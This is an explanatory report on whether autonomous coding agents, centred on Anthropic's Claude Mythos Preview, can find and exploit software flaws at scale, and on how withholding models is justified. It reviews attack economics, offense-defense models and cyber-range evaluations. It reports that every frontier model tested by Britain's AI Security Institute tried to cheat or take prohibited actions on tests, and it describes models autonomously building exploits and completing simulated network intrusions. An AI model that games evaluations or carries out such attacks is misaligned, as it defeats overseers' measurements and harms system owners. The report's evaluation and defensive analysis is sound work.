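# Whether an AI model's autonomous coding ability makes it a cyber-attack threat, and how delayed releases are justified on security grounds

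## Coding agents, software flaws and the dispute over withheld models

A coding agent is a language model that uses software tools to read, write and run code in repeated steps towards a goal, with little human help. Programmers use such agents to build features and fix mistakes. Some mistakes let intruders in, and an agent that understands a program well enough to fix it may also be able to break into it. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic gave this risk as its reason for withholding a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public. Security specialists have since disagreed about how large the danger is and whether withholding a model helps.

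### What a coding agent does in a session

A language model by itself only produces text, by continuing the passage it is given. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, makes it an agent. The scaffold gives the model a set of tools, such as searching files or running a command, carries out whichever one the model selects, and feeds the result back as new text. As the software developer Willison writes in *What is agentic engineering?*, “Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal”.

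*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, uses a routine request as its example. A programmer asks the agent to fix some failing tests, which are small programs that check whether a larger one behaves as it should. The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant files, edits the code and runs the tests again. If they still fail, it uses the new error message to try another fix. A session can include dozens of such actions. The programmer can interrupt at any point and can decide beforehand which actions need permission. An agent can also start subagents, which work separately and return a summary. Whoever pays for the session usually sets a token budget, which limits the amount of text the model may process in one attempt and is a rough measure of the computing used.

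Hunting for security flaws uses the same loop with a different request. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers did this. They placed a program and its source code in an environment with no internet connection, asked the agent in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it work without further help. The agent read the code, guessed where a mistake might lie, ran the program to test the guess, and tried again. It then either reported that it had found nothing or wrote up the flaw with a demonstration. The researchers ran many copies at once, each on a different file, and had another copy judge whether each report was real and worth attention.

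How well an agent finds flaws depends heavily on how reliably its guesses can be checked. When a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, standard tools detect the error almost without fail, so the agent quickly learns whether its guess was right. These tools do not catch flaws such as a login page that admits the wrong person, where the program runs smoothly but does something its designers never intended. Carlini and colleagues concede that they have no near-perfect way to check the model's reports of such flaws.

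### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. (NIST, the American standards institute, also counts weak security procedures.) An exploit is working code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine. The distinction matters throughout the argument about AI because many vulnerabilities never yield an exploit, either because another protection blocks the attack or because the flaw is too limited to be useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) stresses that an attacker needs both a vulnerability and a way to use it.

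CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes how a software flaw is usually handled, from discovery through reporting, validation, repair and public announcement to installation of the patch. CERT/CC is an American centre that has coordinated the reporting of such flaws since 1988. Suppose a web browser contains a mistake that a malicious page could use. It may go unnoticed for years before someone finds it, perhaps a researcher testing the browser, a user who sees something odd, or a criminal. Until the browser's maker learns of it, the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so users have no patch to install. Carlini and colleagues apply the term to any undiscovered flaw, while others reserve it for a flaw that attackers are already using.

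An honest finder reports the flaw to the maker or, if necessary, to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The maker checks the report, ranks it against other reports, and writes and tests a repair. Finder and maker normally keep quiet until then because, as the *CERT Guide to CVD* explains, public knowledge of a flaw can help attackers while users have no remedy. But finders don't wait indefinitely. Carlini and colleagues, for example, promise to publish their findings no later than 90 plus 45 days after reporting them. The queue can be long. When they wrote in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, partly because people had to validate the reports by hand before sending them. Neither of the popular labels strictly fits a flaw at this stage, because the maker knows about it but the public does not.

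Then the maker releases a patch and an advisory, and the flaw typically receives an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It is now an N-day, a vulnerability that is publicly known but not yet fixed on every machine. For anyone slow to update, the danger often begins at this point, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what the maker changed and where to look for the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, call the period before a machine receives its fix the "patch gap", and suggest that N-days are in some ways the more dangerous kind of flaw.

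Even with careful vendors, there is a delay between a fix becoming public and users' devices installing it. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in the open, so a fix is visible in the public source code before ordinary users receive it. For the patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait was 19 days. Microsoft publishes most Windows fixes on one Tuesday each month. Under its managed update service, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of a fleet's enrolled devices, and the forced restart comes only on day 11. Hospitals and factories can be far slower, since medical devices and industrial controls often have to wait for a scheduled maintenance period.

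For a long time, exploits were hard to write, which protected people who updated late. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took attackers a month or more to exploit. The best-known case is WannaCry, a malicious program that spread worldwide in 2017. It relied on EternalBlue, an exploit from a leaked collection of US National Security Agency tools that The CyberWire's *vulnerability management (noun)* likens to a master key, and it struck 59 days after Microsoft issued the fix. Those who had installed the update by then were safe from it. If a model can cut the time attackers need to write an exploit from weeks to hours, an update schedule that used to be responsible becomes risky, even if the model never discovers a flaw itself.

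### What stands in an intruder's way

Patching removes the flaw itself and is the first defence in almost any list of advice. Other defences are also needed because some flaws have no patch, as NIST's *Creating a Program to Manage Security Patches and Vulnerabilities* noted in 2006.

Access control limits what each person and program may do. An intruder who steals a receptionist's password should be able to see the receptionist's calendar but nothing in the payroll system. Network separation limits which machines can reach each other. A power plant's office computers, for example, cannot reach its controls, or can reach them only through a guarded connection, so that a break-in on one side does not spread to the other.

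Other barriers are built into the software. A browser runs each web page in a sandbox, a closed-off compartment with limited access to the rest of the computer. Operating systems shuffle the layout of memory so that an attacker who can write to it does not know where things are stored. Because of such barriers, an attacker must often chain several flaws together. Carlini and colleagues expect models to weaken barriers that only make an attack tedious, since a model run at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. They expect barriers that forbid an action outright to hold up better. They count memory shuffling among the stronger barriers, which seems generous, given that they also describe exploits in which Mythos Preview used one flaw to learn the layout and another to act on it.

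Monitoring and response deal with intruders who get in despite other defences. Computers keep logs, detection tools search them for odd behaviour, and staff disconnect a machine or close an account when something looks wrong. Below, a defended network means one with monitoring, detection tools or staff who respond to an intrusion. These defences make a large difference in practice, because each clumsy attempt risks ending the attacker's operation, whereas an attacker on an undefended network can make mistakes and try everything.

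### The dispute of April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and at first gave it only to roughly 50 partners, so that they could repair important software before comparable models became common. It has since widened access in stages. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had called a model too dangerous for the public since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 in 2019. *Mythos AI alarm bells*, an AFP report published in The Star, described fears of hackers “commanding armies of AI agents” that could easily break through computer defences, but it also reported a suspicion that a company in a fierce commercial race profits from awe at its own product. Few security specialists dismissed the model, but they disagreed about whether it was a break from earlier models or the next step in a progression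 they had long expected.

### Six claims to keep apart

AFP also reported the fullest version of the warning, in which Anthropic and its partners said that the model could search vast amounts of code and chain unknown flaws together at a speed and scale beyond any human, and that this could bring down banks, hospitals or national infrastructure within hours. The warning contains several claims that need different kinds of evidence, and one can consistently accept some and reject others.

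1. Models find flaws in real software. Automated tools have done this for decades, so the point at issue is how much a new model adds. A raw count of discoveries settles little, because a count also rises when people spend more money on looking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence in June 2026, could not tell how much of the surge in reported vulnerabilities came from Mythos Preview's skill and how much from the spending around it. False reports matter too, since somebody has to read them.

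2. Models turn flaws into exploits. This is easier to test, because an exploit either gains control of the machine or fails to, and Epoch AI found the evidence for a jump stronger here than for discovery. It was also what worried Anthropic most. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name it as one of the primary motivations for the restricted release. A result still needs reading with care: much depends on which of the barriers inside the software the testers left switched on.

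3. Models carry out whole intrusions. An exploit may open a single door. A real attack, as the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it, chains dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network, and takes human experts hours, days or weeks. The institute, a British government body, tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for the purpose. Success on a range without defenders supports the claim for weakly protected networks and leaves defended ones open.

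4. Many copies multiply the effect. This is the “armies” part of the fear. Searching code divides up well, since a copy reading one file need not wait for a copy reading another. Even there, a hundred copies do not find a hundred times as much; Carlini and colleagues gave each copy its own file partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. Breaking into one company divides up less well, because many of the steps have to happen in order.

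5. Real attackers gain from this. A capability in a laboratory becomes a harm only when somebody uses it and does better than with the methods already to hand. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker who has an exploit must still find targets, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection, all of which costs time and money. Criminals also have a large stock of N-days that work on neglected machines. Evidence for this claim has to come from observed attacks, and it must separate what the model contributed from what the attackers could have done anyway.

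6. Withholding a model reduces the harm. All the other claims could be true and this one false. A restricted release, which gives a model only to selected users, buys a head start: the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a comparable one. Its value depends on how soon a rival company, or an open-weight model that anyone can download and nobody can recall, reaches the same level. It depends on the restriction holding, and Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin from California's emergency services office, relayed reports that three people had gained access to the model without authorisation, along with Anthropic's statement that it had revoked that access. It depends most of all on what defenders do in the meantime, since a flaw that they have found but not yet patched on users' machines is still there for the next finder.

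## Why skill at coding could become the power to attack at scale

Anyone can examine the reasoning behind the fear of “armies” of agents without access to Mythos Preview. The skills needed to repair code can also be used to break it. If an agent can work unsupervised, its user doesn't need to be an expert, and because it is software, the user can run hundreds of copies at once. If each run is cheap, the attacker can gain more than they spend even when nearly all of the runs fail. Defences that worked mainly because attacking them was tedious then lose much of their value. Most of this reasoning is sound when attackers search for flaws and exploits on their own machines, but it is considerably weaker when they try to break into a monitored network.

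### From repairing code to breaking it

To repair a security flaw, a programmer has to notice that the code does something its author did not intend, work out which input triggers the mistake, and run the program to confirm it. An attacker takes the same steps, then looks for a way to use the flaw instead of fixing it. Carlini and colleagues state that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for such attacks and that its abilities “emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy”. Outsiders cannot inspect the training, so this claim rests on the company's word. If it is right, a developer cannot avoid the danger by leaving hacking out of the training, and any company that keeps improving its coding agent will eventually have a model that can carry out capable attacks.

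In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Meserole (2026) argued that the new cyber skills follow a long trend. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. He cited researchers who forecast in early 2025 that the best models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% in about a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos Preview, slightly above the projected trend. Meserole saw the same steady rise in discoveries of real flaws, from one in a 2024 contest to about 20 by one Google agent a year later.

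That is reasonable evidence that coding ability has grown steadily, but weaker evidence about attacks, because skill at repair and skill at exploitation have not improved together. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model than Mythos Preview, was one of those that scored around 80% on the coding test, but its success rate at developing exploits on its own was close to zero. A month before Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

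Simple multiplication partly explains how a steady trend in coding could produce a leap in attacks. If an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack with probability 0.90^32, or about 3%. At 97% per step, the probability rises to 38%. (The per-step probabilities here and below are illustrations, not measurements.) A seven-point gain per step would look like ordinary progress on a test that scores one repair at a time, but it makes the complete attack eleven times as likely.

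Recovering from mistakes matters just as much. If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, a second try at any step it fails raises that to 99%, which gives it a 72% chance of completing 32 steps. Coding agents routinely practise this kind of recovery when they read an error message and try something else. Real steps differ in difficulty, though, and if the agent cannot do one of them at all, its chance of completing the whole sequence is zero.

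### What copies and low prices add

Autonomy changes who can attack. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that would let them run code on a remote machine, and by morning it had produced a complete working exploit. Because these engineers worked at the company that built the model, their success is a poor guide to what a complete novice could do. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces full automation back to a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which machines found and exploited flaws from start to finish. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) judged that AI tools had since gone well beyond that level and were increasingly free for anyone to use.

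In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan set agents built on two commercial models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to write exploits for a previously unknown flaw in a small JavaScript interpreter, and they produced more than 40. Based on this result, he thinks we should assume that a state's or group's ability to break into systems will soon be limited by how many tokens it can process rather than how many hackers it employs. heise online's *AI and Security* took the work seriously because Heelan, unlike many who make claims in this field, documented exactly what he did and released his tools. Heelan warns that the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex as the one he used.

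His expectation rests on the chance that at least one of many runs succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in N runs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten runs, 63% for a hundred, and more than 99% for 500. When Anthropic searched OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the average run cost less than $20, so a hundred runs would cost less than $2,000.

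The price of a single successful run can understate what an attacker spends, because the attacker also pays for the failures. If each run succeeds with probability p, the attacker pays for an average of 1/p runs per success. Heelan's agent solved his hardest task in a run that cost about $50, but he was running four agents in parallel and puts the true cost closer to $150. It is also hard to say how far prices have fallen, because the comparison is usually between a computing bill and an expert's estimate of how long the same job would have taken by hand.

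Cheap attempts matter most for victims who were never worth an expert's time. Suppose an intruder could make $20,000 from a small clinic and has a one-in-ten chance of getting in, so that an attempt is worth $2,000 on average. That is too little to justify two weeks of a skilled person's work, but enough to justify spending $200 on computing to attack this clinic and then others like it. Meserole expects this shift to fall hardest on small operators in water, energy, health care and local government, whose defences are weak and whose obscurity has protected them until now.

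### Copies that fail together

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A hundred copies of one model were trained on the same text and tend to miss the same things. Suppose each program in a large set has one flaw, and a single run has a 10% chance of finding it in half the programs but only a 0.01% chance in the other half. The average is about 5%, and putting that into the formula predicts that a hundred runs per program will find the flaw in more than 99% of them. The true share is just over 50%, made up of nearly all of the easy half and almost none of the hard half. Ten times as many runs raise it only to about 55%.

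Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, which tested models on mathematics problems and on attempts to make them break their safety rules. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt would fail dropped exponentially as the number of attempts grew, as the formula predicts. The average success rate over many problems improved far more slowly, with its negative logarithm shrinking only as a power of the number of attempts k, roughly a·k^(−b), where a and b depend on the model and the test. They traced the difference to a small share of tasks on which each attempt had a tiny chance of success.

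An attacker who mixes models from several companies, hoping that they overlook different things, may gain less than expected because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of three developers' models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82.

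Neither study was about bug-hunting, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that models may agree only because some questions are hard for everyone. The reason they agree matters little to an attacker, whose extra runs are wasted either way. It matters more to a defender, because a skilled human could still find a flaw that only models overlook.

The formula also assumes that somebody notices the one run in a hundred that worked, which is easy for exploits. Heelan checked whether, after the exploit had run, the program could do something it had no legitimate means of doing, and a script can test that. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) names such dependable checks as one reason hacking suits agents that improve by repeated trial.

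Without a way to check a model's findings automatically, running it many times creates more work for people. If one run in a hundred finds a real flaw and one in ten of the rest reports a false one, a hundred runs yield about one true report and ten false ones, and a person has to tell them apart. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how this burdens software maintainers, since a model writes a plausible but worthless bug report in seconds and an expert spends hours or even days reviewing it.

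People also still have to do some of the work, at least for now. An extortion gang has to choose victims who can pay, negotiate with them, and turn the payment into money that is safe to spend. Suppose breaking in accounts for 80% of the gang's labour and agents take over all of it. The gang can then handle five times as many victims, but running more copies of the agents will not raise that number until it automates the other 20% too. Saboteurs have less of this follow-up work, so it limits them less.

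### Searching offline and breaking in live

The discussion so far assumes that a failed run costs the attacker only a few dollars. That is realistic when the attacker has a copy of the software and can crash it a thousand times in private, starting afresh each time. Heelan separates this offline search from work inside somebody else's network, where one wrong action can end the whole operation. Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish environments that an attacker can reset from those where earlier actions have lasting effects, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures. They allow the attacker as many tries as the budget permits in the first kind of environment, and a single try in the second.

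In a middle case, p is still 1%, but each attempt also carries a 5% chance that the defenders notice and shut the intruder out for good. An attempt then succeeds unnoticed with probability 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.0095, and is detected with probability 0.05. If neither happens, the attacker tries again. However many attempts the attacker makes, the chance of ever succeeding unnoticed cannot exceed 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.05), or about 16%, because each attempt also risks discovery.

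The same calculation for other invented values shows what would help:

| Chance of detection per attempt | Eventual unnoticed success if p = 1% | Eventual unnoticed success if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (offline search) | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 16% | 66% |
| 20% | 4% | 29% |

Against a single watched target, an attacker gains from a better model or careless defenders, but very little from running more copies of the model. More copies help when there are many targets. If an attack has a 16% chance of succeeding at one company, it should succeed at about 16 of a hundred similar companies, provided that the first ones to spot it do not warn the others.

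The more steps an attack takes, the harder it is to complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) weighs the common complaint that an attacker needs only one critical flaw while the defender must fix them all against the fact that each action in an attack is another opportunity for detection. With a 1% risk of detection per step, an intruder gets through 32 steps unnoticed 72% of the time, and with a 5% risk only 19% of the time. But there is usually more than one way in. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) calls the structure of a breach an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that there are many possible paths, any one of which is enough, and that every step on a path must succeed. Ten separate paths with a 3% chance of success each give an attacker about a 26% chance overall, if the defenders do not react to the failures.

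Work an agent does offline can help an attacker against live targets. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can study a target from outside, build an imitation and practise on it before making the real attempt. The target's staff are harder to imitate than its systems. An exploit that an agent develops offline may also work on many machines that run the same unpatched software.

Heelan admits that his experiment is a poor guide to live intrusion. He suggests looking for hints in the automation of a legitimate job, keeping a company's online services running. Engineers who do this job, like intruders, can make permanent mistakes, such as deleting the live database. If firms succeed in selling general-purpose agents that do the job unaided, the same models can probably do much of an intruder's work. When he wrote, Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated the job.

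### Tedium and hard barriers

Whether a defence only slows an attacker down, which Carlini and colleagues call friction, or acts as a hard barrier depends partly on how quickly the attacker can make attempts. If a protection forces the attacker to guess one value in a thousand, a person who needs an hour per guess faces up to six months of work, while a hundred agents that need a minute per guess can finish in ten minutes. If the protection leaves 2^64 possibilities, both fail. Faster attempts therefore make some protections useless and leave others as effective as before.

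In the company's own tests on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network. In several thousand scans, it could not turn any of them into a working remote exploit because of the kernel's layered defences. But when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine, it was able to take full control by chaining together two, three or sometimes four flaws.

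Hard barriers tend to fail through gaps in the way people install them. Heelan's agents got past several modern protections by using known weaknesses and incomplete coverage, as human exploit writers do, without discovering any new general method of defeating them. Such gaps are riskier to leave open when an agent can keep searching for the one place where a protection is missing.

A limit on login attempts should hold up better than most defenses that work by adding friction, because running more copies of a model does not increase the number of tries one account allows. In effect, the attacker has to guess at the pace the live service permits instead of searching offline as fast as their hardware can.

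### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The maker of a piece of software can do almost anything an attacker can do offline, and usually sooner. The nearest precedent is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) dates the technique to 1990. Carlini and colleagues recall that when fuzzers were first used at scale, people worried that attackers would find flaws faster, and attackers did. Defenders then used the same tools far more heavily. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, report that Google had been running fuzzers continuously on more than 25,000 machines since 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects.

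Böhme and Falk also give a reason for defenders to search first. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs and found that doubling the number of machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but that each additional bug in the same time may require another doubling. They imagine Google searching its software for a month on 2.5 million machines and fixing the five critical bugs it finds. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer for a month on twice as many machines has at most about a 15% chance of finding another. With a hundred times as many machines as Google, the attacker finds at most five. If agents behave the same way, a defender who searches thoroughly and fixes bugs promptly leaves few for an attacker to find, even one with far more computing power.

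That law describes a single fuzzer, however, and a new kind of tool starts a new curve. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in a video program that fuzzers had tested heavily. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that a decade of automated analysis never finished OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, because every advance in tools exposes flaws that earlier ones could not reach. AISLE sells bug-finding, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the history of OpenSSL supports it. Fuzzers produce crashes, which somebody with rare skills must still turn into exploits. Agents can now do some of that work too, so fuzzing is a better guide to how AI will affect finding flaws than to how it will affect exploiting them.

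Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model the question simply. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, at random and independently, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. On average, that leaves the attacker with A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. If there are 100 flaws and both sides have equally good tools, the attacker ends up with an average of 9 usable flaws when each side finds 10, 25 when each finds 50, 9 again when each finds 90, and none when each finds all 100. Better tools for everyone therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so nobody can tell where the turning point lies.

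Garfinkel and Dafoe add that defenders gain if automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws. The shared blind spots that make parallel runs less productive would thus also protect a defender who searches with the same model as the attacker. Before coding agents, attackers and defenders seem to have found few of the same flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders were fixing, so fixing them hardly reduced the attackers' stock. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reported estimates from a model of the zero-day market that put the overlap at 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products. HackerOne helped to develop that model. Although its business is running reward programmes for people who report bugs, it concluded in *The Wolves of Vuln Street* that encouraging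 better discovery tools was a more efficient way to reduce the attackers' stock.

The weakest assumption in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is that attackers can no longer exploit a flaw once the defender finds it. The backlog of flaws found by Mythos Preview shows that patching can take a long time, and users must then install the patch. Even automated repair lags behind discovery. In a later DARPA contest described in the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, one AI system identified 77% of the artificial flaws and patched 61%.

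Checking is also harder for the defender, because a maintainer needs to know that a patch removes the flaw and breaks nothing else, while an attacker needs an exploit to work only once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI tools without standard ways to assure the tools' quality, a constraint attackers don't share. The report leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and finds that AI has so far mostly accelerated or scaled up existing methods of attack.

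Carlini and colleagues expect defence to win in the long run, after a transition in which attackers could have the advantage. Some evidence supports this view. Aspen Digital complains that the field has lacked any measure of whether the balance is shifting, but it finds signs that defenders may be gaining, especially in software security. One would expect gains there first, because a browser maker can search its own code for flaws before release and send fixes to users automatically. A hospital with old equipment gets no benefit from the same search until somebody installs the fix.

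The long-run outcome also depends on how many new flaws people add. Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimistic conclusion holds only if defenders find most of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appear. Coding agents can help find flaws, but programmers also use them to write new software, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* warns that AI coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities.

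## Tests in controlled environments

The calculations above used invented success rates. Testers try to measure real ones by letting models attack purpose-built systems, where attacks are harmless and repeatable. The tests range from short puzzles to simulated company networks, and by late 2026 the best models passed most of them. But the simulated networks almost never had staff on duty to notice an intruder, so the results apply better to companies that don't monitor their networks.

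### Puzzles with a hidden answer

In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a string of text, called the flag, in a deliberately weakened system, and the solver proves success by submitting it. A computer can score this instantly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as cryptography, attacks on web applications and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. At the two harder levels, AISI gives each model up to 50 million tokens per run and averages the results of five runs.

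No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. When AISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shortly afterwards, the expert scores were 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview's score fell by more than four points between the two publications, so its three-point gap with GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better. Both models lead the other two by at least 16 points, which is too much to dismiss in the same way.

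Public puzzles become less useful as tests over time because people post solutions online and models then train on them. The testing company Irregular raises this problem in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Scores on Cybench, a widely used public set, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, and some of that rise could come from memorised solutions. But the success rate at the hardest level of Irregular's private tasks, whose designs it does not publish, also rose, from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular changed both models and scaffolds during that period, so the models alone don't account for the rise, but memorised solutions are unlikely to explain it.

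Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, doubted earlier reports of near-human success and ran a new test on 30 web tasks. They chose tasks without published solutions, solved all 30 by hand, and then tested agents with a limit of 50 steps. GPT-4.1 solved nine. GPT-5 solved 19, as did Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5, which had three runs at each task and needed only one success, while Claude Code had a single run.

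Their agents kept failing on the same kinds of flaw. These included faulty business logic, where the application runs smoothly but permits something it shouldn't, race conditions, which depend on exact timing, and flaws open to a database attack whose result the application never displays. In such cases, an agent gets little feedback on whether its guess was right. A better scaffold, with a separate planner and evaluator, did not add to the list of solved tasks but made success more reliable. GPT-5 solved 16 tasks in all three runs with this scaffold, compared with 12 as a single agent. All of these were 2025 models, so the score of 19 will probably go out of date sooner than the list of hard flaws.

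Even a perfect score on these puzzles would leave much untested. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) attributes AISI's move to simulated networks to the puzzles' limited realism, complexity and defensive monitoring.

### How the models came by their flags

A correct flag proves that the model obtained the string, but not that it broke in. The model may have found the flag in an exposed file, reproduced a published solution from its training data or looked one up. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 public challenges, in which the models recovered 1,056 flags. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol reconstruct each attempt, and counted a flag as earned only if the log showed a real attack on the target before the flag appeared. Opus 4.8 was also one of the six models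 tested, and the researchers used judges from two companies to limit any bias towards a judge's own model family.

Between 62% and 87% of the flags met this standard, depending on the set of challenges. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17% to 23%. It also changed how the models ranked, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.60. Security researchers who reviewed a tenth of the cases without seeing the verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine" labels and 86.7% of the "undemonstrated" ones.

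Not all the rejected flags were cheating. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning. Human reviewers concluded that the model had worked out the answer in 115 of them and remembered it from training in nine. The strict score excludes those 115, about 11% of all flags recovered, although working out an answer is a real skill. The model's true ability probably lies between the two scores. Milner and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which agents scored 14.4% on a reused set of challenges and 6.3% in live competitions, a much larger gap than their own.

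AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating on its tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five tried shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited. Cheating makes a test unreliable as a measure of one particular skill, but it doesn't show that a model is less dangerous, because a real intruder can use any way in that works.

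### Doubling times, and a yardstick that ran out

AISI also converts its puzzle results into a length of time to compare models from different years. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then finds the task length at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time using no more than 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. This revision raised the estimated growth in task length from about 2.8-fold a year to almost sixfold.

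Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend, and this method is unlikely to show which, because both models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set. When a model passes every task, testers learn only that its ability exceeds their hardest one. The models also did this with a fortieth of the tokens AISI allows on its simulated networks. Without that limit, AISI expects success rates would be too high to calculate a reliable task length.

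METR, a nonprofit research group, has found a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months for ordinary software engineering. The similarity is consistent with attack skill growing out of coding skill, but larger budgets and better training in general could also explain both trends.

### Whole intrusions on simulated networks

On a cyber range, the model must get through a network of several machines, using what it learns on one to reach the next. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates they would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

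In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. The seven unfinished attempts would have averaged about 18 steps, not much further than Opus 4.6, so most of the improvement came from the three that finished. This pattern is plausible if a few steps are much harder than the others.

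In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, compared with 2 of 10 in an earlier evaluation. These samples are small. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%, so these figures alone cannot establish that the newer Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5.

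A second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, offers some further support. No model had solved it before the newer Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so AISI did not treat its failure as evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI concluded from the May results that cyber capabilities can change when a developer updates an existing model, not only when it launches a new one.

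Models kept making progress on The Last Ones up to the limit of 100 million tokens. A failed run therefore shows only that the model could not finish within that limit, and an attacker who paid for more computing might succeed. But AISI's ranges differed from real companies in ways that favoured the attacker. Experts had built them with a chain of vulnerabilities for the model to find. According to AISI, as late as July 2026 the ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for actions that would set off an alert.

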